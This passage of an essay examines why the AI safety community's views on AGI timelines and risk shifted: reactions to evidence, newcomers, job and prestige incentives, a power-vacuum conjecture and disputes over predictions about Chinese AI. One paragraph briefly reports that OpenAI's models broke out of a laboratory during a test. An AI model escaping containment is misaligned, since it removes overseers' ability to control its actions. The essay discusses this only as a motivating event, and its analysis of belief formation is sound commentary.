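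It is harder to tell whether the evidence moved Amodei. He told CBS that AI's "exponential" growth was a warning sign, and in the video accompanying CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he said he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. Anthropic had also been asking for the option to slow down since June. But he spoke three days after a former employee accused the company of gambling with people's lives, so he would have had a reason to say something like this whatever the evidence was.

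At least one member of the community said that an event had moved them directly. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), someone who makes videos for an AI safety organisation recalled that Yudkowsky's list of lethalities had frightened and convinced them in 2022, but that they had done little about it. They later came to prefer more moderate writers. While helping to make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they had scoffed at the idea that an AI would break out of a laboratory during a test, which OpenAI's models then did. A commenter reacted similarly to an outside evaluator's report on Anthropic.

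The writer admitted that their beliefs had been "heavily vibes based" and that many colleagues had found these dangers obvious before the attack. Evidence changed the writer's mind after four years of hearing from famous people had not. This may have been because the evidence was vivid, and vivid events can easily move people further than they should.

### When the average moves but nobody does

A community's typical view can change without anyone in it changing their mind. If 40 researchers all expect AGI in 2050, and 60 newcomers who all expect it in 2035 join them, the median forecast moves from 2050 to 2035.

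Newcomers probably explain part of what happened after 2022. In the spring of 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. Most of the others had therefore joined around the time of ChatGPT or later. They may have joined because of language models, in which case the evidence changed the community by changing who was in it. The company recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, so the true share of newcomers may have been different.

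Most researchers in the survey did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. Someone who tried to defer to the majority would therefore have moved towards a view that the majority rejected. If enough people did so, the mistaken impression would become accurate. The impression may have arisen because people who expect AGI very soon talk about it more, but Berg and colleagues didn't establish its source.

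Researchers predicted very accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising. But they expected the community to see alignment work and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, when most respondents saw no conflict.

### Jobs, money and prestige

Richard Ngo thinks researchers had bad reasons for seeing no conflict. In *What just happened?*, he argues that people in AI safety accepted arguments that let them take well-paid, prestigious jobs close to power, and that they were too afraid of powerful people to criticise them. For example, some safety researchers joined an OpenAI project to build a model that could browse the internet, on the theory that a model able to look things up would be more honest. The project became the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

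Ngo includes himself in the charge, and says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When another researcher wrote a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, Ngo gave it the strongest downvote the website allowed, apparently because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also accepted Sam Altman's argument that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by using up spare computing power. He stopped believing Altman was sincere only when he heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would create more computing power.

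A member of the research group ACS replied that people's beliefs drift until the rewarding job seems harmless or even helpful, and that people rarely decide to endanger everyone for money. The member called this an "epistemic distortion field" and said that clever people just come up with cleverer justifications. Others objected that some people do resist, and one participant described being trained to reflexively treat the pull of status as a trap.

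This kind of distortion should make people's beliefs vary with their employer, even if nobody trusts a famous person. In the 2021 survey, MIRI staff did give much higher estimates of the risk than people elsewhere. But people also choose employers who share their views, so that pattern would appear even if jobs had no effect on belief. Following people as they changed jobs would be more informative.

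The simplest version of the theory that salaries make people complacent doesn't fit the evidence very well. Leike, Sharma and Coxon all left their jobs with public warnings, and Hubinger gave his while still employed. However, Ngo is mainly talking about the belief that the best response to AI is to join a company that is building it, which a researcher can find convenient even while terrified of AI. Ngo admits that it is hard to know what led any particular person to accept an argument. His best evidence is his candid account of his own behaviour, but it describes only one person.

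### What fills the gap

In *A regime-change power-vacuum conjecture about group belief* (2025), former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposes that both evidence and influence matter. He compares the arrival of language models to the Iranian revolution of 1979, in which many groups with different aims helped bring down the Shah, and then the group best prepared to seize power took over.

In Benson-Tilsen's account, language models surprised nearly everyone and discredited most existing ideas about AI. The two ready-made responses were that the models couldn't do anything impressive and that general AI had arrived or soon would. The first was obviously worse, so the second prevailed, even though it hadn't predicted language models either. People then adopted it because they deferred to others and wanted to share a worldview with them. He thinks they missed another lesson, that writing,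 programming and passing exams turned out to need less general intelligence than anyone had supposed.

On this theory, the timing of a change of mind is weak evidence of whether the new belief is justified. GPT-4 could cause people to all change their minds right after its release, and they could still end up believing whatever the best-organised group had been saying beforehand.

Benson-Tilsen offers his theory only as a conjecture, and says he doesn't know the Iranian history well. The theory has two problems. The field wasn't as short of new ideas as he suggests, since Janus had tried to explain what GPT-3 was actually like by describing models as simulators. And in June 2025, when he was writing, he could still say that language models had done nothing that was interesting, superhuman and general all at once. AI's mathematical results since then make the winning idea look better than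 he expected, though it may still have won for bad reasons.

### The predictions about China

Critics have a good example of people failing to admit a mistake. In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* (2025), a critic collected statements by well-known people in and around AI safety who had dismissed Chinese AI. About two years earlier, for example, Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns against superintelligence, had said on a podcast that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that were close to the best American ones and let anybody download them. The critic asked where the post-mortems on these mistakes were.

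Leahy replied that the race had been entirely American at the time, and that he had since changed his view, as his more recent podcasts would show. He compared the complaint to blaming someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession, when the recession came in 2008. This is only a partial defence, since people use statements about risk to decide what to do next, and two years is not long. When Leahy stopped answering, the critic said Leahy hadn't updated his views at all. Another reader pointed out that Leahy might have stopped because he disliked the critic's tone.

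The journalist Garrison Lovely also disputed his place on the list. He had said only that a long report to Congress contained no evidence of China racing towards AGI, which isn't a prediction. But he conceded that DeepSeek had made the Chinese government more interested in AGI, and that part of a Gwern comment he had shared no longer held up so well. Another commenter had assumed that DeepSeek was mostly copying OpenAI's models, but gave up that view during the argument.

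The critic had combined several separate claims. People who thought Chinese companies were too far behind to matter were wrong. Whether the Chinese government is racing to build AGI is still disputed. The critic overstated China's progress in saying that it had "obviously caught up". Even in December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

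Still, the critic had a point. People conceded a little when someone confronted them, and nobody in the discussion could point to a proper public review of what had gone wrong. Many readers downvoted the critic's comments. The critic's rudeness explains some of the votes, but a community that wants to find its own errors should consider criticism even when it is rude.

### Corrections on the record

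On other subjects, people have corrected themselves in public without much prompting. Rohin Shah changed his mind about alignment before GPT-3 existed. Gwern admitted his mistake about scaling three years before Yudkowsky admitted a similar one, so he wasn't following Yudkowsky's lead. In 2022, Alex Turner turned against his own theorems about power, which removed a reason for worry. Yudkowsky, the most famous person in the field, was then at his most pessimistic and had told everyone a few months earlier to prepare for death with dignity.

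These people also changed their minds about one thing at a time. Yudkowsky, for example, gave up his doubts about neural networks but kept his expectation of FOOM. If they had simply been following a leader, more of their beliefs should have changed together.

But all of them are well-known researchers or writers, the kind of people others defer to. Their corrections reveal little about their readers, who are far more numerous. Someone who copied Cotra's date in 2022 and Kokotajlo's in 2025 without saying so would leave no record of it. One commenter on the post that announced the deference survey had tried asking people where their timelines came from, and complained that they didn't answer or said they had "just heard a lot of people saying this".
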